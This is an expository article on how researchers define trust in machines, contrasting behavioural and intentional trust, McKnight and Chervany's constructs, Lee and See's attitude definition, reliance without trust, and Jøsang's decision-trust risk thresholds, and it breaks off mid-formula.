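# Behavioural and Intentional Trust in Machines and Networks, and Their Relation to Hard and Soft Trust

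## Trust, reliance and the problem of many definitions

Trust in machines is the confidence or willingness with which people depend on technical systems such as autopilots, robots, chatbots and computer networks. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists all study it, but they do not all define it the same way. Behavioural trust is actually depending on something in a particular case, while intentional trust is being willing to depend on it. Either can occur without the other. Network engineers distinguish hard trust, which rests on technical verification, from soft trust, which rests on experience and reputation.

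An everyday case shows how someone can have one of the first two without the other. A driver says she does not trust her car's lane-keeping system, which makes small steering corrections when the car nears the edge of its lane, but she leaves it on. Her distrust is understandable. Tests by the Australasian New Car Assessment Program indicate that some cars steer abruptly and are hard to override, which makes drivers feel out of control, according to the University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives*. Like her, most drivers leave such systems on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American road-safety body, checked nearly 2,400 vehicles brought in for service at dealerships around Washington, D.C. It found lane departure systems switched on in 87% of them, against 51% in a similar study eight years earlier, according to its *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane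 departure prevention* (2024).

Drivers may leave the feature on for reasons other than trust, so the 87% is not the share who trust it. IIHS attributes part of the rise to design changes. More carmakers have moved the control from a button into a settings menu, where drivers are less likely to switch it off, and several offer vibrations instead of the audible alerts that drivers found annoying. In *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, the journal version of the study, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025) looked at systems that keep their last setting each time the car starts, some of which may have been on only because nobody had ever changed the setting.

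Researchers call the driver the trustor and the lane-keeping system the trustee. Trust becomes an issue because of the risk that the car will leave its lane and she will be hurt. She depends on the system to the degree that its actions affect what happens to her. She relies on it when she lets its performance determine an outcome, whatever she thinks or feels about it. Even with the system on, she relies on it very little if she holds the wheel and watches the road, but much more if she looks down to read a message. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied fully on their automated navigation system. It malfunctioned, nobody stepped in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See use the case in *Trust in automation* (2004) to show the possible consequences of unwarranted trust.

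The driver says she does not believe in her car's system. She may still be willing to have it as a backstop, which would be a weak form of intentional trust. Or she may never have been willing, and may simply have given up on the menu. Whether she trusts the car depends on the definition of trust, and there are many definitions.

### The 1996 review and its six constructs

McKnight and Chervany made an early attempt to sort definitions of trust in *The Meanings of Trust* (1996). They classified sixty articles and books by what kind of thing each took trust to be. Eighteen of the works came from management and communication, nineteen from sociology, economics and political science, and twenty-three from psychology. Belief was the most common category (27 works), followed by expectation (23), behaviour (20) and feelings such as security or confidence (19). Fewer works treated trust as an intention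 (9), a feature of institutions or the natural order (7), a personality trait (5) or an attitude (3). The counts add up to more than sixty because 36 works defined trust in more than one category, with an average of 1.9 categories across all sixty.

The sample probably makes the field look more divided than it was. McKnight and Chervany picked works that other researchers cited or that took an unusual view of the definition, and left out works that had merely borrowed someone else's. That is a sensible way to map the range of meanings, but it cannot show how often researchers used each one. Still, the range alone causes problems. If one team finds that trust, defined as a personality trait, leads to cooperation, and another finds no such effect for trust defined as confidence in the courts, their results do not contradict each other, but researchers cannot combine them either.

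Definitions of trust vary partly because disciplines approach it differently. Sociologists tended to find trust in social structures, some psychologists found it in the person, and economists were inclined to treat it as a rational choice. Definitions also vary because researchers can usually measure only one aspect of trust in an experiment, and so define trust as that aspect. The word has many meanings in ordinary English too. McKnight and Chervany counted 24 definitions of "trust" in the 1971 Random House dictionary, the same number as for "love", compared with 8 for "confidence" and 6 for "cooperation".

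Their remedy was to stop looking for a single definition. The field as a whole had too many meanings, they thought, and each individual study too few. They proposed six connected constructs, which cover most of the uses they had found:

- Trusting beliefs: the trustor believes, with some confidence, that the trustee is able and willing to act in her interest.
- Intentional trust (their "trusting intention"): she is willing to depend on the trustee in a given situation.
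- Behavioural trust (their "trusting behavior"): she voluntarily does depend on the trustee, with some sense of security, although harm is possible.
- Dispositional trust: she has a consistent tendency to trust, across many situations and trustees.
- System trust: she believes that impersonal safeguards and normal conditions make it safe to depend on something.
- Situational decision to trust: she has a standing intention to depend on whichever party turns up in one kind of situation.

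The first three constructs form a chain in which beliefs lead to intention and intention leads to behaviour. McKnight and Chervany took this order from the theory of reasoned action, which the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen developed to explain how people's thoughts lead to their actions. Intention comes between beliefs and behaviour because beliefs are often too remote from behaviour to predict it well. Fred Davis had already found this pattern with technology in a 1989 study of information systems, where people's belief in a system's usefulness predicted their intention to use it, and that intention predicted actual use. The other three constructs can all affect intention, and a trusting disposition can also do so through beliefs.

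The chain alone does not explain the driver's behaviour, since it predicts that someone without the belief will lack the willingness, and that someone without the willingness will not depend. The side routes help, because she may think poorly of the steering and still assume that regulators would not let a dangerous feature onto the road, which is system trust. Inertia is harder to fit in, because a driver who has never thought about the setting has no intention for the model to explain. McKnight and Chervany also built the model for relations between two people, offered it as a proposal, and called for experiments to find out where it stops applying. Relying on a car is quite different from the relations between bosses and subordinates they had in mind.

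### The two definitions most used for machines

Research on machines has relied on two other definitions, which place trust at different points in the chain. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), also about people at work, defines trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor is willing because she expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and she is willing whether or not she can monitor or control that party. This makes trust an intention, which follows judgements about the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity and precedes actual risk-taking. The definition spread far beyond management. Lee and See found 203 citations of the article in April 2003, and *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) puts the figure at more than 27,000.

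Lee and See, engineers at the University of Iowa, wanted a definition that would suit automation, and they moved trust one step earlier. They defined it as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They worked from a four-step version of Ajzen and Fishbein's scheme. Beliefs supply the information, and an attitude is a partly emotional evaluation of those beliefs that inclines a person towards some intention. If circumstances allow, the intention then becomes behaviour, which in the case of trust is reliance.

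Trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also affect whether she relies on it. If researchers use "trust" to mean the behaviour, or even the intention, they cannot separate the effect of trust from the effects of these other factors.

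McKnight and Chervany had considered attitudes and left them out, partly because few authors used the term and partly because attitudes had predicted behaviour less well than beliefs and intentions. So the dispute concerns whether an overall evaluation of a machine explains anything that particular beliefs about it and a willingness to use it do not. Attitude was the rarest category in the 1996 count, and intention was not much more common (the count left out the Mayer article, which McKnight and Chervany discussed separately), yet the standard definitions of trust in machines come from these two categories.

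| Step | In the driver's case | Who calls it trust |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | She thinks the system steers correctly | McKnight and Chervany ("trusting beliefs") |
| Attitude | She feels, on the whole, that it will help her stay in lane | Lee and See |
| Intention | She is willing to let it steer | Mayer and colleagues; McKnight and Chervany ("trusting intention") |
| Behaviour | She lets her safety rest on its steering | McKnight and Chervany ("trusting behavior"); Lee and See call it reliance |

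If we take the driver at her word, she does not trust the system in Lee and See's sense, and something else must explain why she uses it. On Mayer's definition, she trusts the system if she accepts being exposed to what it does, and a driver who grips the wheel so that she can overrule it probably does not accept this. A researcher who equated trust with use, and measured use from the settings menu, would count her among the 87%.

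### Whether researchers on AI now agree

Researchers do not agree on how to use the word "trust". Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, find that psychologists use "trust" to mean an assessment of what a system can do, a willingness to rely on it, or the behaviour of relying on it. They regard all of these uses as justifiable and ask only that researchers specify which one they mean. They also list twelve questionnaires, ranging from three to forty items, and observe that such scales often ask people both whether they trust a system and whether it is reliable, although the second question is about the grounds for trust. Among narrower reviews, Ng and Zhang (2025), in *Trust in AI chatbots*, found notable inconsistencies across forty articles in how researchers define and measure trust, and *What Can Robots Teach Us About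 Trust and Reliance?* (2025) reports a continuing lack of consensus in research on robots.

Some recent authors deal with the problem by combining definitions. The definition that *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) presents as the most common joins Mayer's willingness to be vulnerable to Lee and See's situation of uncertainty. The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI went further in 2019. Its definition, quoted in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), treats trust as a set of beliefs about the other party ("trusting beliefs"), a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation ("trusting intention"), or both. The terms come from McKnight and Chervany, who kept the two separate. Because the definition joins them with "or", two people can apply it correctly to our driver and reach opposite answers. It also leaves out actual dependence.

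Researchers agree more on the need to separate what people think of a machine from what they do with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as a subjective perception and reliance as observable behaviour, and they note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Everett and colleagues likewise separate perceived trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. In practice, people still conflate them. bidt's *The concept of trust in interdisciplinary research on human AI interaction* points out that people often treat the rate at which users accept an AI assistant's output as a measure of trust, especially in software development, though a user can accept the output without trusting the assistant. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* proposes using "trust" for several variables in the process that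 leads to trusting behaviour: a general propensity, a judgement of one trustee and an intention to rely. McKnight and Chervany recommended something similar in 1996.

Some philosophers would reject most of this discussion. Everett and colleagues recount their objection that real trust requires a trustee that can be moved by goodwill or respond to a commitment. On this view, a machine can do neither, so a person can rely on it, as on a chair, but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues answer that people do treat AI systems as things they can trust. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is evidence about how people think and talk, but the philosophers could reply that those people are mistaken. Their objection, though, is mainly about whether "trust" is the right word. A driver can be willing to let a machine steer but never do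 so, or can let it steer unwillingly, and willingness and behaviour would still differ if we called both of them reliance.

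## Behavioural trust: actually depending on something

When the driver looks down to read a message, she leaves the steering to her car. Whether this is behavioural trust depends partly on things an observer could not see. Under McKnight and Chervany's definition, she must depend on the car voluntarily and with some sense of security, even though harm is possible. They add that the trustor makes little or no use of control. They had two people in mind, so the conditions need some adapting to fit a driver and a car.

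### The conditions

McKnight and Chervany say least about the word "voluntarily", which they take from the sociologists Lewis and Weigert, and do not specify how much pressure makes an act involuntary. Mayer and colleagues make it clearer what the word excludes, describing two cases that an onlooker would mistake for trust. An employee may act as if he trusts a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. People may also cooperate because they have no alternative.

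Dependence means that the trustor has something at stake in what the other party provides, which gives that party some power over the trustor. McKnight and Chervany think the trustor also gives the other party an obligation to act on the trustor's behalf, as a client does with a lawyer. The trustor depends on the other party only for some purposes, so a patient who depends on her doctor for a diagnosis would not depend on him to fly a plane.

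They set no minimum for the possible harm, but there must be one. Someone who lets a music app choose the next song depends on it, but has so little at stake that "trust" seems too strong a word. For Mayer and colleagues, risk separates behaviour from willingness. Being willing to take a risk is not itself risky, whereas "behavioral trust is the assuming of risk". In their account, a farmer who plants a crop takes a chance on the rain but does not trust the weather, because he has not made himself vulnerable to an identifiable party. A lane-keeping system is easier to identify than the weather, but it still does not quite meet their description, since they meant a party that the trustor sees as acting with a will of its own.

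The trustor must also feel safe and comfortable about depending. McKnight and Chervany support this with dictionaries and an etymology that traces "trust" to the Old Norse *traust*, a feeling of security. The condition excludes people who depend on something but are anxious or fearful about the result.

For example, a supervisor who keeps control by watching an employee through a video camera depends on the camera to assure him that the employee is behaving properly, so he does not depend on the employee. The standard is "little" control, so the driver still meets it if she glances up from her message now and then.

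### Why the construct needs indicators

A video of the driver would show that she had looked away from the road, but not whether she did so voluntarily or felt secure. This makes trusting behaviour hard to measure directly, although McKnight and Chervany believed that researchers could do so. Their other proposal, to treat trusting behaviour as a latent construct, is more promising. Researchers would infer it from several measurable signs, much as they infer intelligence from answers to test questions.

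In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In experiments with such games, some researchers called the decision not to defect "trust", and others called it "cooperation". McKnight and Chervany objected to equating the two. They argued that cooperation is a consequence of trust, and that it is only one of many acts that can demonstrate trust. Neither objection matters much if cooperation is treated only as an indicator of trust.

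They found thirteen indicators of behavioural trust in earlier work and thought that any act of depending on something, or depending on it more, would arguably count as one. Most have a fairly natural counterpart with machines.

| Indicator in McKnight and Chervany | Possible counterpart with a machine |
|---|---|
| Placing resources or authority in the other's hands | Giving a shopping agent a payment card |
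| Reducing one's control over the other | Turning off the request for approval before each step |
| Widening the other's discretion | Letting a coding assistant decide which files to change |
| Committing to a possible loss that hangs on the other's actions | Letting software trade with one's savings |
| Giving open and honest information | Telling a health chatbot how much one drinks |
| Allowing the other to influence one | Revising a diagnosis after seeing an AI's prediction |
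| Entering an informal agreement | None that is obvious |

The remaining six are cooperating, bargaining under risk, increasing one's vulnerability, taking risks, reducing the rules that bind the other party, and involving subordinates in decisions. Some of these are specific acts, while "taking risks" and "increasing one's vulnerability" come close to restating the definition. All six concern dependence or control, but they don't directly show whether the person felt secure. Using several indicators protects a researcher against the quirks of any one of them, but less so when a single outside cause affects them all. For example, someone in a hurry may give an assistant their payment card, turn off its approval requests and give it access to every file in the same afternoon.

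McKnight and Chervany themselves had doubts about trusting behaviour as a construct. *What is Trust?* (2000) dropped it from their model because the acts already had other names, such as cooperation, information sharing and risk taking, though it noted that all of them involve one party depending on the other. Their 2001 chapter, *Trust and Distrust Definitions*, restored behaviour under the more cautious name "trust-related behavior". The 2000 paper also has a short passage on "thing-trusting", which allows researchers to adapt the constructs for beliefs and intentions to things as well as people. The model did not include behaviour at that point, so applying the behavioural construct to machines goes a step beyond what they proposed.

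### Four people who use machines

Suppose a chemical plant orders an operator to run a process through an automated controller. She depends on the controller, people could get hurt if it fails, and she may even feel secure, but this is mere reliance because she has not chosen to depend on it. Orders seldom cover everything, however. If she has to leave the controller on but may either watch the gauges or go and make tea, going to make tea is her own choice. To the extent that she relies on the controller more than the order requires, and is comfortable doing so, she shows behavioural trust. The manager who gave the order may also show it, since he chose to make the plant's output depend on the controller.

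A passenger whose only way to reach the hospital is a driverless shuttle is in a similar position. Mayer and colleagues quote the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom trust involves choosing one action in preference to others even though someone may disappoint you. The passenger has no other action to choose, so her ride is mere reliance, and voluntariness is again the deciding factor. The answer is less certain if she likes the shuttle and would take it even if there were a taxi outside. McKnight and Chervany do not make clear whether "voluntarily" means that she had a choice or that she acted willingly, and on the second reading she does show behavioural trust. Yet her record of journeys would look the same as that of a neighbour who hates every minute. In practice, few passengers have literally no alternative, since they can usually stay at home or ask for a lift. It is probably better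 to say that the harder it would be for a passenger to refuse, the less we learn from the fact that she got in.

A programmer who has an AI assistant write her code and checks every line before using it is similar to the supervisor with the camera. But the camera works partly by changing how the employee behaves, since he knows that someone is watching, while the programmer's checks only let her catch errors the assistant has already made. If she can catch all of them, the program's correctness depends on her reading and not on the assistant, so she neither behaviourally trusts the assistant nor relies on it for correctness. She still relies on it to save her time, and for any mistake too subtle for her to notice, she relies on it for correctness as well, perhaps without realising it.

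The last person is an accountant who is late with a report. She pastes in figures from an AI summary, half suspecting that one of them is wrong. Nobody ordered her to use the summary, she has checked nothing, and a wrong figure could cost her client money. She depends on the summary without feeling secure, so this too is mere reliance. McKnight and Chervany require only *relative* security, which allows for the small doubts that most people have about most tools, but not for the sinking feeling she has as she sends the report.

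Suppose the accountant has pasted in such figures every month for two years. If she still feels uneasy each time, she relies on the summary without trusting it, as before. If the unease has worn off and she no longer thinks about the risk, the theories differ. Luhmann would call her state confidence, which is what people have when they leave home each morning without considering whether to take a weapon. Mayer and colleagues agree with him that trust requires a person to recognise the risk. McKnight and Chervany objected to his use of the word "confidence", and their definition requires only that harm be possible. But they also write that trusting behaviour implies accepting risk, and it is hard to say that the accountant has accepted a risk she never thinks about.

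Some philosophers might doubt that felt security is necessary for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes "therapeutic trust", as when parents leave the family car with a teenager who they believe may well abuse their trust, hoping that the responsibility will make the teenager more responsible. If this is real trust, then people can trust without feeling secure. But this exception matters little for ordinary machines, because a lane-keeping system, for example, does not steer more carefully when its driver relies on it.

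### Reliance without trust

These cases support a more general objection, that an act of reliance does not show trust. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, describe reliance as what a person does after delegating a task to a system. Their example is a physician who delegates predictions to a medical AI and then accepts its output. Such reliance can follow from trust but need not. They borrow the phrase "reliance without trust" from Loi and colleagues for cases where the user has very little or no trust in the system.

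Philosophers use a similar phrase for something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they usually define trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", though they disagree about what the factor is. Annette Baier identified it by how people react when things go wrong. People who trusted can feel betrayed, or at least let down, while people who merely relied can only be disappointed. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a paper on honesty, social roles and AI alignment, cites her example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed in him, but not betrayed.

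Kant's neighbours, unlike the anxious accountant, were fully confident, but Kant had made no commitment to keep to his schedule. So "reliance without trust" can mean that a person relies on something she has doubts about, or that she relies with complete confidence on something that owes her nothing. A survey might detect the first kind but would probably miss the second, because the neighbours would have rated Kant as highly reliable.

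McKnight and Chervany's conditions rule out the accountant's case but not that of Kant's neighbours, who depended on him voluntarily, felt secure, could have missed an appointment, and did nothing to control him. By the wording of the definition, the neighbours showed trusting behaviour. We can exclude them only if we treat the remark that depending on someone confers an obligation as a further condition, since Kant had accepted none. But then nobody shows trusting behaviour towards a lane-keeping system either, because a car cannot take on an obligation, although its manufacturer can.

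The philosophers who reserve trust for parties capable of goodwill or commitment would accept that consequence. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) quotes a definition of mere reliance as "acting in light of the probability that technology will perform successfully", and questions what "trusting" an AI adds to this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, the philosopher Karen Jones drew a slightly different line in 1996, holding that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". That leaves room for an AI system if it qualifies as an agent, and almost certainly excludes the car. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the word more broadly, partly because talk of trusting an AI seems appropriate in some cases. The broader use seems reasonable for describing what people do with machines.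 Without it, the operator who is only obeying orders and the one who happily goes to make tea would both count as merely relying, and we would need a new word for the difference between them.

The problem of evidence remains even when the term is used more broadly. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, trace the behavioural tradition to the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who in 1958 defined trust in an event as expecting it and acting on that expectation when one would lose more by being wrong than one would gain by being right. This definition included a state of mind, but later experimenters tended to infer it from players' moves, treating a high proportion of cooperative choices as high trust. Players also change their moves because they make mistakes or get bored, and a researcher who counts only moves will record these changes as changes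 in trust.

The same difficulty affects software research that measures trust by whether people accept an AI assistant's output. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise such studies because time pressure, the task and the consequences of a mistake can also affect acceptance. Many developers say they distrust the accuracy of these tools but adopt them anyway. Raees and Papangelis add that acceptance does not show whether a person followed the AI or had already reached the same answer herself. In the second case, she may not have relied on the AI, let alone trusted it.

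### The case for looking at behaviour

Those who study behaviour can fairly reply that behaviour is what causes accidents. Lee and See point out that inappropriate reliance on automation can compromise safety and profits. In a fatal crash in the United States in 2016, a car that was steering itself and controlling its own speed failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway in strong sunlight. The driver was supposed to keep watching the road. Liu and Hiraoka (2019) report in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* that he had held the steering wheel for 25 seconds in the 37 minutes before the accident. Driving this way was equally dangerous whether he did it out of trust in the car or out of boredom.

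Behaviour can also be measured after the fact. Investigators could establish how long the driver held the wheel, although nobody can ask him what he was thinking. Liu and Hiraoka regard trust as a psychological activity that no instrument can observe directly, and reliance as the way it shows in behaviour. They suggest that a camera could track where a driver puts his foot when the car ahead slows down, and so help estimate whether he is ready to brake. A questionnaire would be of little use to a carmaker that wants to warn the driver in time.

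The crash also shows the limits of this reply. Liu and Hiraoka infer that the driver trusted the system too much, and they also suggest that he may have been overconfident about his ability to take over in time. Both explanations fit the 25 seconds. We can predict that someone who drives like this is in danger without choosing between them, but we probably do have to choose to prevent the danger. A driver who overrates the car needs to learn what its camera can miss, while a driver who overrates himself needs to learn how long it takes to look up, understand the scene and brake.

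So it makes sense to record reliance as reliance, and to speak of behavioural trust only when there is some evidence that the person acted voluntarily and felt secure. Current practice is looser. Benk and colleagues, who reviewed 1,156 articles, included studies of trusting behaviour if their authors called what they measured "trust", and excluded studies of reliance. That rule is sensible for a review of research on trust, but two experiments could record the same click on the same button and only one would be included.

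A log can sometimes provide evidence of voluntariness without an interview, if it covers a change in people's options. If the employer withdraws the order, the operator who was only obeying can switch the controller off, and if a bus route opens, the unhappy passenger can take the bus. The log would distinguish them from people who carry on as before, though some of those may do so out of habit. An operator may also switch the controller off without distrusting it. Mayer and colleagues propose that people take a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation, so an operator who takes over by hand on the day the plant starts processing a more toxic chemical may trust the controller as much as she did the day before.

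## Intentional trust: being willing to depend

Intentional trust is the willingness to depend on something, whether or not one actually does. On a day when the operator runs the plant by hand, she may still be quite willing to use the controller, though the log records only that she did not use it. McKnight and Chervany define intentional trust in nearly the same words as trusting behaviour, but with "is willing to depend" in place of "depends" and without "voluntarily", presumably because willingness is already voluntary. Willingness comes in degrees, so researchers can measure it on a rating scale.

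The condition about control also applies to intentional trust. McKnight and Chervany exclude people who are willing to depend on someone only because they can punish him if he lets them down. Other authors call this deterrence-based trust, but McKnight and Chervany regard it as a form of control. The conditions about risk and dependence apply too, but the risk and dependence are only prospective.

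### Acts, beliefs and forecasts

Some small aircraft have a button that a passenger can press to make the plane land itself if the pilot collapses. A passenger who would press it without much worry has intentional trust in the system, even though she will probably never touch the button. By contrast, an operator who is only obeying orders depends on the controller every day but may not be willing to.

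The passenger's willingness to depend on the system also differs from her belief that it works. She may think it would land the plane safely 99 times in 100 and still refuse to try it on a clear day with a healthy pilot, because a 1% chance of crashing is a lot to accept for a demonstration. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Audun Jøsang (2007) quotes Falcone and Castelfranchi's observation that the possible damage may be so great that someone refuses to depend, however unlikely the failure and however large the payoff. Someone can also be willing without much belief that a system works, for example if they make it a rule to try every new app.

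Some definitions of trust require both the belief and the intention. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) quotes one in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to B's actions. By that definition, the passenger on the clear day does not trust the system. Describing her as having the belief without the intention seems more informative, because an engineer can then see that better safety statistics might not persuade her to depend on it.

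A person's willingness to depend on something also differs from her forecast of whether she will. In *What Trust Means in E-Commerce Customer Relationships*, McKnight and Chervany (2001) broke their constructs into parts that researchers could measure, and split trusting intention in two. Willingness to depend is a readiness to make oneself vulnerable to the other party. The subjective probability of depending is how likely a person thinks she is to depend on that party. The passenger is very willing to use the landing system but thinks she almost certainly never will, while the operator under orders is certain that she will use the controller tomorrow but would rather not.

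Researchers can narrow this gap by asking a conditional question, such as how likely the passenger would be to press the button if the pilot collapsed. Even then, she might be willing to press it but expect to panic. A forecast of her behaviour reflects everything that affects it, including orders, habits and opportunities, so it probably predicts use better than willingness does but measures trust less well. In online shopping, which McKnight and Chervany studied, willingness and forecast may rarely differ, since nobody has to buy from a particular website and the website is nearly always available.

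The word "intention" is therefore a little misleading. A driver may be willing to let her car park itself but have no plan to do so, because she enjoys parking. She has a trusting intention in the technical sense, although in ordinary English she intends to park it herself.

### Whether intentional trust is general

McKnight and Chervany's 1996 definition treats trusting intention as specific to a person and a situation, just like trusting behaviour. It does not support the common gloss that behavioural trust concerns a specific case while intentional trust is a general willingness to depend. They think that people gradually form a mental picture of the areas in which they can depend on someone. Mayer and colleagues also tie willingness to the expectation that the other party will perform "a particular action", and Baltes and colleagues find that both philosophers and psychologists treat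 trust as dependent on context, so that someone may trust a party with one task and not with another.

The gloss may be appealing because acts and willingness do differ. An act of depending happens once, whereas willingness can last for years and cover many acts. A passenger may be willing to press the button on any flight in that plane, but her willingness still concerns one system and one task.

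"In general" could also have three broader meanings. A person might be willing to depend on one trustee for any task, on any trustee in one kind of situation, or on almost anyone for almost anything. Each has its own name in at least one scheme, but none is trusting intention as the 1996 paper defines it.

Stephen Marsh, who built one of the earliest computer models of trust in the 1990s, distinguishes three kinds of trust in the textbook chapter *And so, to Calculations*. Basic trust is what a person has before considering any particular trustee, general trust is trust in one trustee, and situational trust is trust in one trustee for one purpose. For example, Marsh trusts his brother in general, but would not let him fly a plane that Marsh was sitting in. The table lists these terms alongside the six constructs from 1996.

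| | In one kind of situation | Across situations |
|---|---|---|
| One particular trustee | Trusting beliefs, trusting intention and trusting behaviour; Marsh's situational trust | None of the six; Marsh's general trust |
| Any trustee | Situational decision to trust; system trust (a belief about safeguards, not about the trustee) | Dispositional trust; Marsh's basic trust |

The most natural reading of "willing to depend on it in general" belongs in the top right-hand cell, where McKnight and Chervany have no construct. The omission makes sense if people's willingness varies by task. Marsh fills the cell with an estimate, which a person might reach by averaging her trust in the trustee over past situations or, if she is an optimist, by taking the highest value. Suppose someone's trust in a chatbot is 0.9 for spelling, 0.8 for recipes and 0.1 for drug doses. The average is 0.6 and the optimist's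 figure is 0.9. Both are far above her trust in it for drug doses, so she should not use either to decide whether to take a dose it recommends.

The philosopher Lars Hertzberg would object to dividing trust up by task. In a passage that *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* quotes, he argues that when he trusts someone, "it is *him* I trust", and that he cannot distrust the person in certain respects. If he kept the final say over which matters to trust someone on, he would not have placed his trust in that person. Hertzberg thinks reliance, by contrast, rests on beliefs about particular things the person can do.

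This is the strictest version of the idea that trust covers one trustee across tasks. It is consistent with a patient trusting her doctor completely but not wanting him to fly her anywhere, because she trusts him to know his limits and not offer. A chatbot that attempts whatever anyone asks gives its users no such protection, so they have to judge for themselves which tasks to give it. For most machines, then, willingness needs to be specified by task, even if Hertzberg is right about people.

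The remaining candidates concern more than one trustee and correspond to the situational decision to trust and to dispositional trust. Disposition and intention are sometimes hard to tell apart because both are described as willingness. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) describes dispositional trust as an individual difference in "how willing one is to trust another", and separately reports a definition of trust as willingness to depend on another agent, without mentioning a situation. The paper keeps the two apart and studies situational trust, which belongs to one task and may change as new information arrives. But a reader who combined the two phrases could easily conclude that intentional trust is a general trait.

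Someone who says she is "generally willing to trust AI" might mean that she would give one assistant any job, that she would let any translation program translate her emails, or that she is an easy-going person. Each meaning would lead a researcher to a different prediction about whether she will use a new medical chatbot.

### From trusting intention to decision trust

The 1996 definition reached computer science largely intact. *Analysing the Relationship between Risk and Trust* (Jøsang and Lo Presti, 2004) adopted it with one notable change, letting the trustor depend on "somebody, or something". In his later chapter, Jøsang requires the trustor to be a "thinking entity", one that can assess information and make decisions, but allows the trustee to be anything, including a cryptographic key (a string of data that software uses to encrypt messages or prove who sent them). Allowing the trustee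 to be a thing removes most of the difficulty of applying a definition about two people to a person and a car.

Jøsang calls trust in this sense decision trust and contrasts it with reliability trust. Following the sociologist Diego Gambetta, he defines reliability trust as the subjective probability that another party will perform an action on which one's welfare depends. McKnight and Chervany's subjective probability of depending instead concerns what the trustor will do.

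The following example shows how reliability trust and decision trust differ. The organisers of a fire drill ask a woman to abseil from a third-floor window on a rope that looks old and worn. She thinks it could snap, so she refuses. If a real fire later traps her on the third floor and the rope is the only way out, she will probably use it. Her reliability trust has not changed, since she thinks the rope is as likely to snap as before, but her decision trust has. Jøsang considers this perfectly rational, because she is now weighing the danger of the rope against the danger of the smoke.

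Jøsang's terms do not exactly match the older ones. Reliability trust is close to a trusting belief but narrower, because it reduces the trustee's competence, honesty and benevolence to a single number. Decision trust is worded like a trusting intention, but he also describes it as a decision to enter into dependence, and thinks people would most naturally measure it as yes or no. The passenger in the small plane, by contrast, is willing to use the landing system but has made no decision. The difference between willingness and decision hardly matters for a program that must accept or refuse a transaction, because it acts as soon as it decides.

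### The point at which an agent becomes willing

If willingness depends on both the chance of success and the stakes, we can calculate where it begins. Jøsang and Lo Presti start with a risk-neutral agent, one that neither seeks nor avoids risk and depends on another party whenever it expects to gain on average. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the chance of success, *G* what it gains from success and *L* what it loses from failure. Its expected gain is then

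*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is above zero when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a shopkeeper could let a program translate a leaflet for tourists. A good translation would save her $10 and a bad mistake would cost her $90 in reprinting, so her threshold for relying on the program is 90/(10 + 90), or 0.9. She thinks the program has a 0.85 chance of getting it right, so on average she would lose $5 by using it (0.85 × $10 − 0.15 × $90), and a risk-neutral shopkeeper would be unwilling. Now suppose she only wants a handwritten sign for the window, where a mistake would cost her $10. She still gives the program a 0.85 chance of getting it right, but the gain and the loss are now equal, so the threshold falls to 0.5 and she can expect to come out $7 ahead.

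The success rate she requires depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If the loss from a failure is 99 times the gain from a success, the program has to succeed more than 99% of the time before she would use it. This is one reason people may reasonably refuse to depend on a machine that they think is very good. An engineer who offers them more evidence of its accuracy may not be addressing their concern, which may be the size of the loss relative to the gain.

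The gain and the loss are relative to what would happen if the agent did not depend. At the drill, someone who stays inside is safe, so she would lose everything by falling, and the threshold is close to 1. In the fire, if staying inside means certain death, she loses nothing more by falling. *L* is zero, and so is the threshold, so any rope with some chance of holding is worth using. Jøsang and Lo Presti also give the example of a bank deposit, where the interest is small and the depositor could in theory lose everything. At 3% interest, a risk-neutral person comparing the account with perfectly safe cash would need to be more than 97% sure of the bank. People are usually far surer than that, but Jøsang and Lo Presti explain the choice by the lack of an easily available safer option.

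People do not follow the threshold closely. In another of Jøsang and Lo Presti's examples, a lottery sells a million tickets at $1 each for a prize worth $900,000, so each ticket loses its buyer about ten cents on average. They suggest that a buyer might value the thrill of taking part at eleven cents, which would make one ticket just worth buying, but a second ticket would not double the thrill. This makes the purchase fit the calculation, but it is a rather weak explanation, since one could explain almost any purchase by adding a thrill of the right size.

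People also care how much of their money is at stake. A purely risk-neutral agent would put its whole fortune into any bet with a positive expected gain, and hardly anyone would do that. Jøsang and Lo Presti therefore let an agent's attitude to risk determine the largest share of its capital that it would stake, given the chance of success and the gain per dollar. Their example of such a rule is

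*F* = *p*^(*λ*/*G*)

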